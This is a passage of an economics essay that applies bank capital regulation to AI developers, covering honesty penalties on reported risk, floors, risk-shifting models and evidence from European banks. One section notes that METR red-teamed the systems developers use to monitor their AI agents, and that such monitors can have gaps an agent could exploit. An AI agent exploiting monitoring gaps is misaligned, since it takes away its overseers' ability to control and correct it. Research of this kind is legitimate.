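Raising its reported value-at-risk by $1 costs a bank $1 of capital now, but saves it $20 later if its loss exceeds the report. If the bank has reported its median loss, this happens half the time, so the extra dollar saves $10 on average. At the 95th percentile it happens 5% of the time, so the average saving is $1. Beyond that point, raising the report costs more than it saves. The bank's expected capital is therefore lowest when it reports its true 95th percentile, and the regulator doesn't need to know that figure. An honest bank's average capital also equals its expected shortfall, so its capital reflects the whole tail even though it reports only a value-at-risk.

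Migueis illustrates this with a bank that loses $800 million in an average year and has a 95th-percentile annual loss of $2,513 million. He doubles both parts of the requirement for safety, so each dollar of excess loss adds $40 of capital. One year in 100, this bank would need more than $103 billion in capital. Banks might doubt that a regulator would enforce such a requirement, so he limits the penalty to 12 times the average loss of the past ten years, slows its growth, and carries the rest forward.

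The figures with limits below come from his simulations. Most of those without limits follow from his formula.

| What the bank reports | Average capital with the limits | Average capital without them |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $9,430m | about $32,000m |
| Median ($485m) | $10,400m | about $18,200m |
| 80th percentile ($1,126m) | $11,267m | about $11,300m |
| 95th percentile ($2,513m), the truth | $8,315m | $8,315m |
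| 98th percentile ($3,783m) | $9,220m | about $9,200m |

A bank needs the least capital when it reports its risk honestly, with or without the limits. With the limits, however, a bank that reports zero risk needs only 13% more capital than an honest one, because its requirement is then roughly 12 times its average past loss, regardless of its future risk.

The mechanism suits a fast-changing product because a company that makes its product safer can lower its reported risk right away, without waiting ten years for old losses to drop out of its record.

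### Why the penalty fails for rare disasters

Suppose an AI product has a 6% chance each year of losing its developer $10 billion, and otherwise loses nothing. The 95th percentile of its annual losses is $10 billion, so with the doubling, an honest developer must always hold $20 billion of capital. A developer that reports zero needs no capital until the accident, and then must hold $400 billion for a year. That averages $24 billion, so honest reporting requires less capital on average, but only if the regulator can make a company raise $400 billion after a disaster.

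Migueis's limits cap the penalty at 12 times the average loss of the past ten years. That average is $600 million in the long run, so the dishonest developer needs at most $7.2 billion of capital on average, and lying is much cheaper than telling the truth. The limits make the penalty believable for a bank that has losses every year, but they leave it too small to deter lying by a company whose losses are rare and huge.

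Bankruptcy also weakens the penalty, because a developer destroyed by the accident never pays it. Migueis replies, correctly, that a bank has some incentive to be honest as long as its managers see some chance of surviving the next year, but that incentive may be too weak. Even without the limits, honesty costs this developer less only if its chance of surviving the accident is better than five in six. A developer that reports zero also has no required capital to absorb the loss, which makes it less likely to survive.

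The calculation also assumes that capital will cost as much next year as it does today, and Migueis acknowledges that banks would probably report too little if next year's capital costs less. If the bank in the table counts a dollar of next year's capital as 80 cents, its cheapest report is about $2,250 million instead of $2,513 million. A regulator could fix that with a slightly larger penalty. But if the bank is desperate enough to count next year's dollar as 25 cents, its cheapest report is $1,126 million, less than half the true figure. Begley and colleagues suspect that the banks they studied did this, since a bank short of equity gains a lot by saving capital now and may find it easier to raise capital later. A start-up racing to release its next model could have the same reason to understate its risk.

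A regulator could try to cover the tail by asking developers to report their once-in-1,000-years loss. Each dollar of loss above the reported figure would then add $1,000 to the capital requirement, and the regulator would have almost nothing to check the report against. A developer that reported its once-in-100-years loss instead would have a 90% chance of going ten years without exceeding it, compared with 99% for an honest developer.

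Migueis therefore prefers to ask for the 95th percentile and multiply it by a safety factor of no more than about five. That is enough for the bank in the example, whose once-in-1,000-years loss is 4.2 times its 95th percentile. But for the heavy-tailed losses in the previous section, which have an index of 1.1, the once-in-1,000-years loss is 35 times the 95th percentile, so a factor of five would be far too small.

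Like the Basel loss record, the mechanism counts only losses in the company's own accounts. If a developer never paid the outsiders it harmed, its counted losses would never exceed the risk it reported. The mechanism could work well for an agent that often makes small payment errors, but catastrophic risks need other safeguards.

### Floors and flat minimums

Cruder rules limit how much a company can gain by lying. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms, a bank that uses internal models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. Migueis would also keep the standard formula, without its loss history, as a floor under his mechanism.

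A floor can make honest companies hold too much capital and discourage them from buying worthwhile safety measures. Suppose the standard formula gives $16.1 billion for the earlier AI product and doesn't account for the measure that halves the probability of the worst accident. The floor is then $11.7 billion, although the correct requirement with the measure is $8.6 billion. The measure is worth $250 million a year to society but saves the owners only about $144 million, so they will not buy it if it costs $200 million a year.

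A leverage limit goes further by requiring capital of at least a fixed share of total assets, regardless of their risk. Basel III sets this share at 3%. The economist Jürg Blum argued for such a limit using a 2008 model, which Mariathasan and Merrouche used to plan their tests. A bank with almost no capital gains the most from understating its risk, because its owners have little to lose. The regulator also can't do much to punish the bank afterward, because there is little left to take. A flat minimum helps with both problems by ensuring that the bank has capital to lose, which would also make Migueis's penalty more effective.

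The evidence supports using both kinds of rule. The 2012 version of *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* tested whether the risk-weighted ratio or the simple leverage ratio better predicted bank failures from 2007 to 2010. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio did better where a crisis was unlikely, but the leverage ratio was more reliable where a crisis was likely. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes the leverage ratio as a back-up and a sense check on banks' models. It also explains that regulators had once abandoned the ratio because a bank that needs the same capital for every loan has a reason to choose the riskier ones.

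Total assets would be a poor basis for a flat minimum capital requirement for AI developers, because a developer that rents its computers can have few assets and still release a dangerous model. Usage or the computing power used in training would be better, though neither reflects how careful the developer is.

A regulator can also compare companies with each other. Mariathasan and Merrouche report that Britain's Financial Services Authority asked banks to assess the same portfolio with their own models and got a wide range of capital requirements. An AI regulator could ask every developer to estimate the risk of the same agent in the same job, and question those whose estimates were unusually low. But Plosser and Santos warn that a company that expects the comparison may report what it thinks the others will report. The comparison also can't reveal an error that all the companies share.

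### Who would check an AI developer's estimate

METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, is the nearest thing to a bank examiner for AI. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticizes the report's reliance on a staff survey, because earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. It adds that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

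The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By May, Anthropic had the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, so even a good outside review did not cover the company's best model.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent 11 weeks with internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main result, that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The two figures don't directly conflict, because METR compared the models' recent rate of improvement with their earlier rate, whereas the August report compared the speed of research with and without AI.

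Anthropic's own published figure on the newer measure was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, a correction that an outsider with only public data could not have made. Staff opinion would not have helped either, since employees in informal polls thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

This is no evidence that Anthropic lied. Its estimate was well within METR's margin of error, it had invited the reviewers, and no capital charge depended on the answer. A charge would give a developer a much stronger reason to mislead. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Anthropic's assessment of two older models, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

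Public scrutiny is no substitute for review by a regulator, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy, as bank examiners are.

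METR has also red-teamed (attacked to look for weaknesses) the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. A capital formula that gave credit for a monitoring system would need tests like these, because a system can look complete on paper and still have gaps that an agent could exploit.

### Who pays the checker

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Taking no payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but AI companies still give METR access and free use of their models. A developer that disliked a review could refuse the next one, and donations might not pay for continuous checks of every large developer.

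Several American proposals would instead have developers hire government-licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require this of the largest developers, and Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers. Before 2008, companies that issued securities shopped around for the credit-rating agency that would give them the best rating. A verifier that wants repeat business has the same incentive to be lenient as those agencies had, and competition among verifiers strengthens that incentive.

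Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to certify the safety of electrical goods. Weil answers that when the laboratory began in 1894, it was backed by fire insurers, who lost money if it was wrong. Manufacturers pay now, but a faulty product would mostly hurt their customers, so those customers want an honest test. People who are harmed by AI but are not customers have no such influence over the developer.

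The government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but Weil points out that this would take the same expertise it lacked when it turned to verifiers in the first place. Choosing a verifier takes less expertise than checking its work, so a regulator could charge developers a fee and assign the verifiers itself. Developers then couldn't pick a lenient one.

Weil would rather have insurers estimate the risk, because they lose their own money if they underestimate it. He concedes that this works only for losses an insurer could pay. For a larger catastrophe, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so he would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. A regulator could impose the same duty on developers that calculate their own capital charge. If internal documents showed that a developer had reported a lower risk than its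 staff believed, the regulator could punish the developer while it still had money to pay.

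## Why more capital could lower or raise the risk a company chooses

A company that reports its risk honestly still decides how much risk to take, and a capital requirement can lead it to take more or less. Economists have argued about this since the 1970s, almost always with banks in mind. The main reason to expect more capital to make owners careful is simple, while the arguments against it are more varied and each depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI developers.

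### The option to walk away

Owners with limited liability don't have to cover the shortfall when their company owes more than it has. Suppose a company has $100 million of assets and two possible projects. The safe one turns the assets into $105 million for certain. The risky one turns them into $120 million or $80 million with equal probability, an average of $100 million. The safe project is worth $5 million more on average, but the owners get only what remains after the company repays its debt (ignoring interest).

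| Debt | Capital | Owners get from the safe project | Owners get on average from the risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| $98m | $2m | $7m | $11m |
| $90m | $10m | $15m | $15m |
| $80m | $20m | $25m | $20m |

With $98 million of debt, the owners choose the risky project and gain $4 million. The lenders lose $18 million if it fails, or $9 million on average. This is called risk shifting. Each extra $1 million of capital reduces the owners' gain from gambling by $0.5 million, and that gain reaches zero at $10 million of capital.

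A lender who expected owners to take more risk after borrowing would charge more or refuse to lend. Insured depositors have no reason to do either, which is why the problem is worst in banking. AI developers have little debt compared with banks, so their owners can't gain much at lenders' expense. But the owners could also leave suppliers unpaid if the company failed, and Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments are several times its cash. They could leave accident victims unpaid too, and victims are worse off than depositors because nobody insures them. A harm larger than the company's assets works like a debt that comes due only after an accident, as in Shavell's model.

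### Losses too large for any capital

In the example, $20 million of capital covers the worst result in full. Perotti, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2011), in *Capital Regulation and Tail Risk*, study banks whose worst loss would exceed any capital they could plausibly have. The owners never bear all of such a loss, so more capital does less to deter them from risking it. It can even encourage them to take the risk, because a bank with capital to spare can take a moderate loss without falling below the legal minimum.

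Suppose the risky project now returns $123 million half the time, $90 million 45% of the time and nothing 5% of the time, or $102 million on average. The safe project still returns $105 million. Capital must be at least 10% of assets, and a company that falls below 10% must close or quickly raise new capital, which costs its owners $10 million.

| Capital | Owners get from the safe project | Owners get on average from the risky project | Choice |
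|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $15m | $16.5m | Risky |
| $15m | $20m | $19m | Safe |
| $25m | $30m | $30.75m | Risky |
| $45m | $50m | $49.75m | Safe |

Owners with $15 million of capital would have only $5 million left after the moderate loss, too little to make the company worth rescuing, so they choose the safe project. Owners with $25 million would have $15 million left and still meet the requirement, so they choose the risky one. Owners choose the safe project again only if they have more than $40 million.

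The first half of this argument fits AI developers very well, because the harms people fear most from AI would exceed any developer's capital. The second half would apply only if developers feared breaching a minimum capital requirement, and then mostly to those with the most capital. Perotti and colleagues want regulators to give special attention to banks with unusually high capital, but they don't conclude that less capital is better. They favor banning extreme bets or making them cost more in advance. A tax on expected uncovered harm would raise the cost in advance.

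### Fewer assets, but riskier ones

Koehn and Santomero, in *Regulation of Bank Capital and Portfolio Risk*, show that a higher capital requirement can make a bank's assets riskier and the bank more likely to fail, even if its owners don't plan to leave its losses to others. They assume the owners have a fixed amount of capital and dislike risk but accept some for a higher return. A stricter requirement makes the bank smaller, which lowers its risk and its income. Some owners respond by replacing safe assets with riskier ones that earn more.

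Suppose a bank has $5 million of capital and the requirement is 5% of assets. It makes $100 million of safe loans, which earn one percentage point more than its deposits cost, or $1 million a year. The regulator then raises the requirement to 10%, so the bank can lend only $50 million. If it puts half of that into risky loans that earn three points more than its deposits cost, it still makes $1 million. But suppose that in a bad year safe loans lose 3% of their value and risky ones lose 30%. The bank would now lose $8.25 million and fail, whereas its old portfolio would have lost $3 million, which its capital could have covered.

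Kim and Santomero (1988), in *Risk in Banking and Capital Regulation*, find that how far a bank goes in this direction depends on how much its owners dislike risk. Cautious owners may already be safe enough without the rule. Those below a certain level of caution shift toward riskier assets, and a flat requirement can't guarantee that their probability of failure stays within the regulator's limit. The paper's solution is a separate requirement for each asset:

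requirement = (expected return on the asset − cost of deposits) ÷ (highest allowed return on capital − cost of deposits)

If the regulator allows a return on capital 20 points above the cost of deposits, safe loans need 5% capital and risky loans need 15%. The bank's $5 million then supports $100 million of safe loans or $33 million of risky ones. Both earn $1 million, so the bank gains nothing by choosing the riskier loans.

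The model leaves out limited liability. Silva (2007), in *Capital Regulation and Bank Risk Taking*, reports that the economist Jean-Charles Rochet added it in 1992 and found that even correct weights weren't enough, and that regulators might also need to require a minimum amount of capital that doesn't depend on the size of a bank's assets.

An AI charge based only on usage would be flat, like the 10% requirement. A developer whose capital supported only half as many tokens would sell them to whoever paid the most, and an agent that moves money probably earns more per token than a chatbot that drafts emails. Risk weights could prevent this, but the formula above would be the wrong one because it treats a high return as a sign of danger. That is reasonable for loans, but a dangerous AI product may earn no more than a safe one, because its price doesn't reflect the harm it does to outsiders.

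The argument also holds only if the owners dislike risk and can't add capital. That could be true of a private start-up whose founders have most of their wealth in it. It fits Anthropic poorly, because the company has just raised tens of billions of dollars by selling shares, and investors who own many companies care less about the risk of any one of them. According to Silva, the economists Frederick Furlong and Michael Keeley argued in 1989 that a bank run to maximize the value of its shares always takes less risk when its capital requirement rises.

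### A requirement that starts next year

A capital requirement can affect how much risk a company takes before the requirement comes into force. In a 1999 model by Jürg Blum, which Silva reworks, a bank can get more capital only by earning it. A bank that expects to need more capital next year may therefore take more risk this year to earn it.

Suppose a company can finish this year with $10 million of capital for certain, or gamble on a 60% chance of $18 million and a 40% chance of bankruptcy. If it survives, it can invest $60 million next year and make a $6 million profit.

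| Next year's requirement | Average final capital if careful | Average final capital after gambling |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16m | $14.4m |
| 30% of the investment | $13.3m | $14.4m |

Without a requirement, every surviving company earns the full $6 million, so the owners don't want to risk missing it. With the requirement, a careful company can invest only $33.3 million and earn $3.3 million, while a company that gambles and wins has exactly the $18 million it needs to invest the full $60 million and earn $6 million.

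Silva confirms Blum's main result but shows that a high enough requirement can still bring risk below the level the bank would choose without regulation. The requirement might have to be very high, and the bank would lend less. How high it must be also depends on the bank's starting capital, which the regulator has to know.

The leading AI developers can raise capital from investors without having to earn it first. A struggling start-up may be more like Blum's bank, because investors want to see an impressive product before they buy more shares. If a regulator announced a capital requirement two years ahead, such a start-up might rush out a risky model to attract investors, although the notice would also give sounder companies time to raise the capital.

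### Future profits and the fear of losing them

So far, most of these examples have treated the company as if it had little to lose beyond its capital. A company that expects large profits for many years also loses those if it fails. Economists call the present value of these profits franchise value. In Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, a bank avoids a gamble as long as

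this year's gain from gambling ≤ probability of failure × franchise value

A capital requirement reduces the immediate gain from gambling, because owners have more of their own money at stake. But if capital is costly, the requirement also reduces future profits, so owners have less to lose if the gamble fails. Hellmann and colleagues show that the second effect outweighs the first when a bank values future profits almost as much as present ones. More capital then makes gambling more attractive.

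The first company in this section, with $2 million of capital, gained $4 million by choosing the risky project. Suppose its future profits are worth $9 million. The risky project has a 50% chance of destroying them, an expected loss of $4.5 million, so the owners choose the safe one. Now suppose the regulator requires $6 million of capital, and each extra dollar has a carrying cost of 6 cents a year. The gain from the risky project falls to $2 million, and whether the owners still choose the safe one depends on how they discount the future.

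| Yearly discount rate | Present value of the added carrying cost | Future profits are now worth | Expected loss from gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $2m | $7m | $3.5m | Safe |
| 4% | $6m | $3m | $1.5m | Risky |

In the second row, the requirement causes a company that would otherwise be careful to gamble. This requires an unusual combination, in which owners discount the future at only 4% but pay much more than that for capital. Patient founders who have to sell shares to less patient outsiders might fit. The result also disappears if capital costs the owners nothing extra, so it depends on the same carrying cost as the pricing condition.

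Repullo (2002), in *Capital Requirements, Market Power, and Risk-Taking in Banking*, replies that banks can pass this cost on. In his model every bank faces the same requirement, and all of them respond by paying depositors less interest. A bank's franchise value is

μ ÷ (ρn²)

where μ measures how costly it is for depositors to use a bank farther away, n is the number of banks and ρ is the return that owners require. The capital requirement doesn't appear in the formula, because depositors pay for it. Only the larger stake remains, so a high enough requirement can always support an outcome in which all banks are prudent. Repullo adds that a requirement tied to risk can do this with less capital.

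Competition still affects how much risk banks take in this model. Without regulation, banks are prudent when margins are high, gamble when margins are low, and may do either in between, according to the summary in *Competition in Banking* (Martinez-Miera, 2025).

AI developers could pass on the cost of a common requirement by raising prices, as long as customers couldn't easily switch to a foreign developer or a free model that the rule didn't cover. The cost would hardly matter to the richest developers even if they couldn't pass it on. If Anthropic had to raise $50 billion of extra capital at a carrying cost of 2%, it would pay $1 billion a year. Discounted at 12%, those payments have a present value of about $8 billion, less than half a percent of the roughly $2 trillion the company was worth when its shares began trading. A small developer with thin margins could lose a much larger share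 of its future profits.

The more serious problem is that the model assumes a careful company keeps its future profits. In a race, it may lose them to a rival. Suppose an AI developer has a 20% chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion if it tests its product fully. If it skips the tests, the chance rises to 30%, but there is a 5% chance of an accident that ruins the company first. The expected value to the owners is $200 billion if the company tests and $285 billion if it doesn't. An extra $50 billion of capital adds only $2.5 billion to the expected cost of skipping the tests. The owners would need $1.7 trillion at stake before they chose to test. The prospect of large profits, which makes a bank in the model cautious, leads this developer to take the risk.

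### What the arguments predict

These arguments lead to different predictions about what companies do when a requirement rises, or when they have more capital than it demands.

| Argument | Prediction | Where it should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Walking away | More capital lowers risk | Companies with very little capital |
| Losses beyond any capital | Capital above the minimum allows more tail risk | Companies well above the minimum |
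| Fewer but riskier assets | A flat requirement makes the business smaller and each dollar of it riskier | Companies at the minimum that can't raise capital |
| Gambling ahead of a requirement | Risk rises before the rule takes effect | Companies that depend on profits for capital |
| Lost future profits | A costly requirement raises risk | Companies that can't pass the cost on |

A test has to measure both total risk and risk per unit of business, because they can move in opposite directions. If the bank that had to shrink to $50 million had put only $5 million into risky loans, its loss in a bad year would have been $2.85 million, slightly less than before. But its loss per dollar lent would have risen from 3% to 5.7%, so a study of average loan quality alone would make the bank look more dangerous. For harm from AI, the total matters more to the public. If a developer halves the use of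 its models and each use becomes 50% riskier, expected harm still falls by a quarter.

Comparing flat and risk-weighted capital rules would help distinguish between the two arguments. The shift toward riskier assets should appear under a flat rule and shrink as the risk weights become more accurate, whereas the benefit of having more at stake should appear under both. The comparison should also analyze weak and strong companies separately, since an average could hide a fall in risk in one group and a rise in the other. It should measure risk by actual losses or failures where possible, because weak banks tend to understate their risk.

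## What banks did when their capital requirements rose

Regulators have raised bank capital requirements often enough for economists to test these arguments, but fair comparisons are rare. Regulators usually raise the requirement for every bank at once, often after a crisis, when companies want fewer loans anyway. The best studies therefore use cases where the requirement rose for some banks but not for similar ones.

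A higher capital requirement can change how much business a bank does, how risky that business is, and how likely the bank is to fail. Economists know most about the effect on the amount of business, because loans are easy to count, and least about the effect on failure, because few large banks fail.

### Lending less instead of raising capital

In October 2011, during the euro crisis, the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to increase their core tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits, from 5% to 9% of risk-weighted assets within eight months. The increase surprised banks and analysts, according to *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020), so few banks could have prepared for it. The authority picked the largest banks in each country until they made up half of that country's banking sector. A medium-sized bank could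 therefore be included in one country while a bank of the same size elsewhere was not.

*Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk, 2018) summarizes a study that compares the two groups. Banks in the exercise raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the others. Their core tier 1 capital grew by 19%, but capital at the other banks grew just as much. The difference came from risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the ratio, which banks in the exercise cut mainly by lending less to companies and households.

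To check that companies hadn't simply wanted fewer loans, the study looked at companies that borrowed from several banks. Banks in the exercise cut their syndicated lending by 17 percentage points relative to the others. Companies that had relied heavily on these banks then grew more slowly, by 4 percentage points in assets, 6 in investment and 5 in sales. The slowdown was mostly among companies without listed shares, which have fewer other ways to raise money.

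One likely reason the banks didn't raise capital is debt overhang. When a weak bank issues new shares, its existing debt becomes safer, so part of the new shareholders' money in effect goes to its lenders. Banks in the exercise that had more subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, were more likely to shrink. An AI developer with large commitments to suppliers could hesitate to sell shares for the same reason.

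Mosk blames the short notice and the use of a ratio as the target, since a bank can improve a ratio by shrinking. In the American stress test of 2009, regulators instead told banks how much new capital to raise. The choice between these targets is less obvious for AI, because while less lending is a loss when healthy companies need credit, a charge for expected harm is supposed to reduce sales of products that do society more harm than good. However, a developer might also cut useful products. If it sold 15% less of everything, its expected harm and its useful work would both fall by about 15%.

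Higher capital requirements also reduce lending when there is no emergency. Under Basel II, two French banks lending to the same company can need different amounts of capital for the loans. Fraisse, Lé and Thesmar (2020), in *The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements*, use those differences to estimate that raising required capital by one percentage point reduces lending by 2.3% to 4.5%. They also estimate that a company whose loans need a point more capital overall cuts investment spending by 2.7% and employment by 0.8%.

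From 2000, Spanish banks had to deduct provisions from their profits in good years for losses they had not yet identified on any particular loan. The provisions built up a buffer that could absorb losses in bad years, much as capital does. The required amount depended on a bank's mix of loans, so the rule affected some banks far more than others. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply*, compared different banks' lending to the same company and found that when the rule began, the banks that had to provision more cut their lending more.

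After the crisis hit in 2008, the banks with larger buffers cut their lending less. In the 2017 version of their study, Jiménez and colleagues estimate that an extra percentage point of buffer increased credit to companies by 9 percentage points, employment at those companies by 6 points, and their chance of survival by 1 point. An AI developer with spare capital might likewise be able to keep paying for monitoring and safety staff after an expensive accident, when it would need them most.

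The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. An earlier draft of the French study, also called *The real effects of bank capital requirements*, estimated a 10% fall in lending, more than twice the top of the published range. The 2012 version of the Spanish study estimated a 2.7% gain in employment, less than half the later figure.

### Customers who go elsewhere

When Spanish banks cut their lending in 2000, the companies that borrowed from them hardly suffered. Other lenders replaced the lost credit within three quarters, and Jiménez and colleagues found no effect on the companies' assets, employment or survival. Companies could not switch lenders as easily in the crisis, which is why the buffers mattered so much then.

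Before the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority set a separate capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time. Uluc and Wieladek (2016), in *Unintended consequences of higher capital requirements*, combined those requirements with data on every new British mortgage from the spring of 2005 to the spring of 2007. When a bank's requirement rose by one percentage point, the average size of its new mortgages fell by 5.4%. The published article, *Capital requirements, monetary policy and risk shifting in the mortgage market* (2018), lowers the estimate to 4%, or £6,000 on a £150,000 loan. Competing banks in the same area whose requirements hadn't risen increased their loans by a similar amount, but finance companies outside the banking system did not.

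The surcharge on the largest banks had the same effect in the United States. Giovanni Favara and two co-authors found that the banks subject to it lent less to companies, but total lending to companies didn't fall because borrowers moved to other banks. Migueis and Peirce (2025), in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*, cite this among a dozen studies of the surcharge. Unlike the American borrowers, French companies could replace their loans only to a limited extent.

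This movement is partly good for bank regulators, because borrowers can still get credit and a loan may do less damage at a small bank than at one whose failure would endanger the whole system. In AI, such a shift would be mostly harmful, because the danger comes from the product and moves with the customers. Suppose a capital rule causes a fifth of a developer's customers to leave for an exempt rival whose product is twice as likely to do harm. Total expected harm then rises by a fifth, even though the regulated developer's own record improves. Switching AI models can also be quicker than finding a new bank, since many companies already keep a backup model from a second developer.

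A rule that covered every AI developer would leave customers fewer alternatives, just as Uluc and Wieladek expect less switching when a requirement applies to the whole banking system. They also mention a Basel III arrangement in which countries apply each other's increases in capital requirements to foreign branches. AI has no such arrangement, and one would not cover models that customers download and run themselves.

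### Whether the remaining business was riskier

The British banks cut mortgage lending most for borrowers who had proved their income. Lending to first-time buyers and to people with a poor credit history didn't shrink. Under the rules of the time, every mortgage had a risk weight of 50%, so a loan to a risky borrower earned more interest than a loan to a safe one but needed no more capital. A bank that wanted to build up capital from its profits therefore had a reason to prefer the risky borrower.

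This is close to what Koehn and Santomero's argument about fewer but riskier assets predicts for a flat requirement. A commenter on Uluc and Wieladek's summary objected that the real cause was the flat weight, which already favored risky borrowers before the requirement rose. The objection is fair, and it makes the result more useful for AI, because a usage charge that was the same whatever an agent was doing would have the same flaw, and raising the charge would make the flaw matter more. But Uluc and Wieladek measured whom the banks lent to, and did not show that more of the borrowers defaulted.

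Norwegian banks, by contrast, shifted toward assets with lower risk weights after a 2013 reform raised their capital requirements. In *Risk-weighted capital requirements and portfolio rebalancing*, Juelsrud and Wold (2018) found that banks raised their capital ratios by cutting risk-weighted assets, mostly by lowering their average risk weights. They lent less to companies relative to households. Home loans usually have much lower risk weights than company loans, so the banks responded to the weights as a regulator would hope. Small companies bore much of the harm, as their employment grew more slowly.

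*Norwegian banks' adjustment to higher capital requirements* (Winje and Turtveit, 2014), a central bank memo, gives a somewhat different account of the largest Norwegian banks. Over the five years it covers, they adjusted mainly by keeping their profits instead of paying them out. But their risk-weighted assets fell while their total assets grew, so by this measure too their average asset became safer. Whether the assets really became safer depends on how well the weights reflect risk. A bank can also lower its average risk weight by changing its models, and a banking system full of mortgages is in trouble if house prices collapse, even if mortgages have low risk weights.

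The strongest evidence that capital requirements can increase risk comes from the rest of Europe. From 2014, European countries phased in additional requirements for banks that were important to their economies, over several years and in different amounts for different banks. *Has regulatory capital made banks safer?* (Dautović, 2019) studies 205 of these banks in the European Union and Norway, comparing banks in the same country and quarter whose requirements differed.

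These banks raised capital and didn't shrink. For each percentage point added to the requirement, their highest-quality capital grew by an estimated 9% to 13%. But their average risk weight rose by 6 to 7 percentage points, from about 51%.

Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets with an average risk weight of 51%, and capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, or €5.1 billion. If its capital grows by 9–13%, to about €5.6–5.8 billion, and its risk-weighted assets grow to €57–58 billion, its capital ratio is still about 10%. The bank has more capital relative to its total assets, but not relative to its measured risk. Consistent with this, Dautović finds no significant change in the average bank's capital ratio. Banks that had been within two points of the minimum did raise their ratios, by 0.83 points for each point added to the requirement.

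Mispriced risk weights can't easily explain this result, because assets with higher weights need more capital. Dautović suggests that banks wanted riskier assets for their higher returns. The average risk weight rose by 1.6 to 2.1 points less at medium-sized and large banks with above-median interest income than at less profitable banks of the same size. That fits the argument that owners with few future profits to lose are more willing to gamble. But banks with plenty of spare capital behaved much like those near the minimum, which is evidence against the idea that spare capital lets a bank take more risk.

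The size of the effect is uncertain. When Dautović allows for any trend each bank was already on, the estimated rise in the average risk weight drops to 3.1 points, probably because some of these banks were becoming riskier before the requirement changed. Among large banks, those with approved internal models reported a rise 3.6 points smaller than those using standard weights. They may have taken less risk, or they may have understated it, as many banks had done under Basel II, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude assets that banks move off their balance sheets, which would make the true rise larger.

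Dautović also checked whether banks changed their behavior between September 2009, when the European Commission announced its plans, and the start of the requirements in 2014. The banks that later faced a requirement mostly behaved like the others. This is some evidence against Blum's prediction that banks take more risk before a stricter rule takes effect, but it isn't strong, since nobody yet knew how large an increase each bank would face.

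In Spain, banks with small buffers took more risk. In late 2008 the Bank of Spain lowered the minimum level of provisions, which helped banks close to the old minimum most. According to the 2012 study, these banks' extra lending went disproportionately to small companies and companies with little capital, which is what banks gambling on recovery would do. Banks that entered the crisis with large buffers favored companies with better credit histories. This supports the argument that owners take more care when they have more at stake, and the evidence comes from a period when they could really have lost it.

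The results suggest that a rule's effect on risk depends on its details. Where the risk weights were flat, banks moved toward riskier customers. In Norway, where the weights differed between companies and households, banks moved their lending toward the group with the lower weights. Accurate weights don't seem to be enough to prevent risk-taking, though, since unprofitable banks elsewhere in Europe accepted higher capital charges to earn more. An AI regulator should expect a developer that is losing money and falling behind to accept the charge for a dangerous product too, even if that charge is correct.

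### The surcharge on the largest banks

The capital surcharge on the largest banks is the closest thing in banking to a charge for harm to others. If banks respond to it as they would to a price, they should cut back on the activities that raise the score used to set it.

Migueis and Peirce use the steps in the surcharge to test whether it affects banks' behavior. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that grows past a threshold needs another half a percentage point of capital, or $5 billion. At a carrying cost of 3%, that is $150 million a year. If the surcharge matters to banks, those just below a threshold should limit their growth more than those in the middle of a step.

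The main sample has 276 yearly observations of 40 banks around the world from 2013 to 2021. A bank counts as just below a threshold if a rise of about 5% in its score would take it across. The table shows the difference in growth over the following year, in percentage points, between banks just below a threshold and other banks. The estimates in the first column adjust for lasting differences between banks, such as one bank always growing faster than another.

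| Activity | Adjusted for lasting differences | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Securities the bank trades or may sell | −18.7 (significant) | −5.2 |
| Claims on other financial institutions | −4.1 | −7.7 (significant) |
| Underwriting of new shares and bonds | −11.2 | −7.7 |
| Total exposures | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Overall score | −0.9 | −0.9 |

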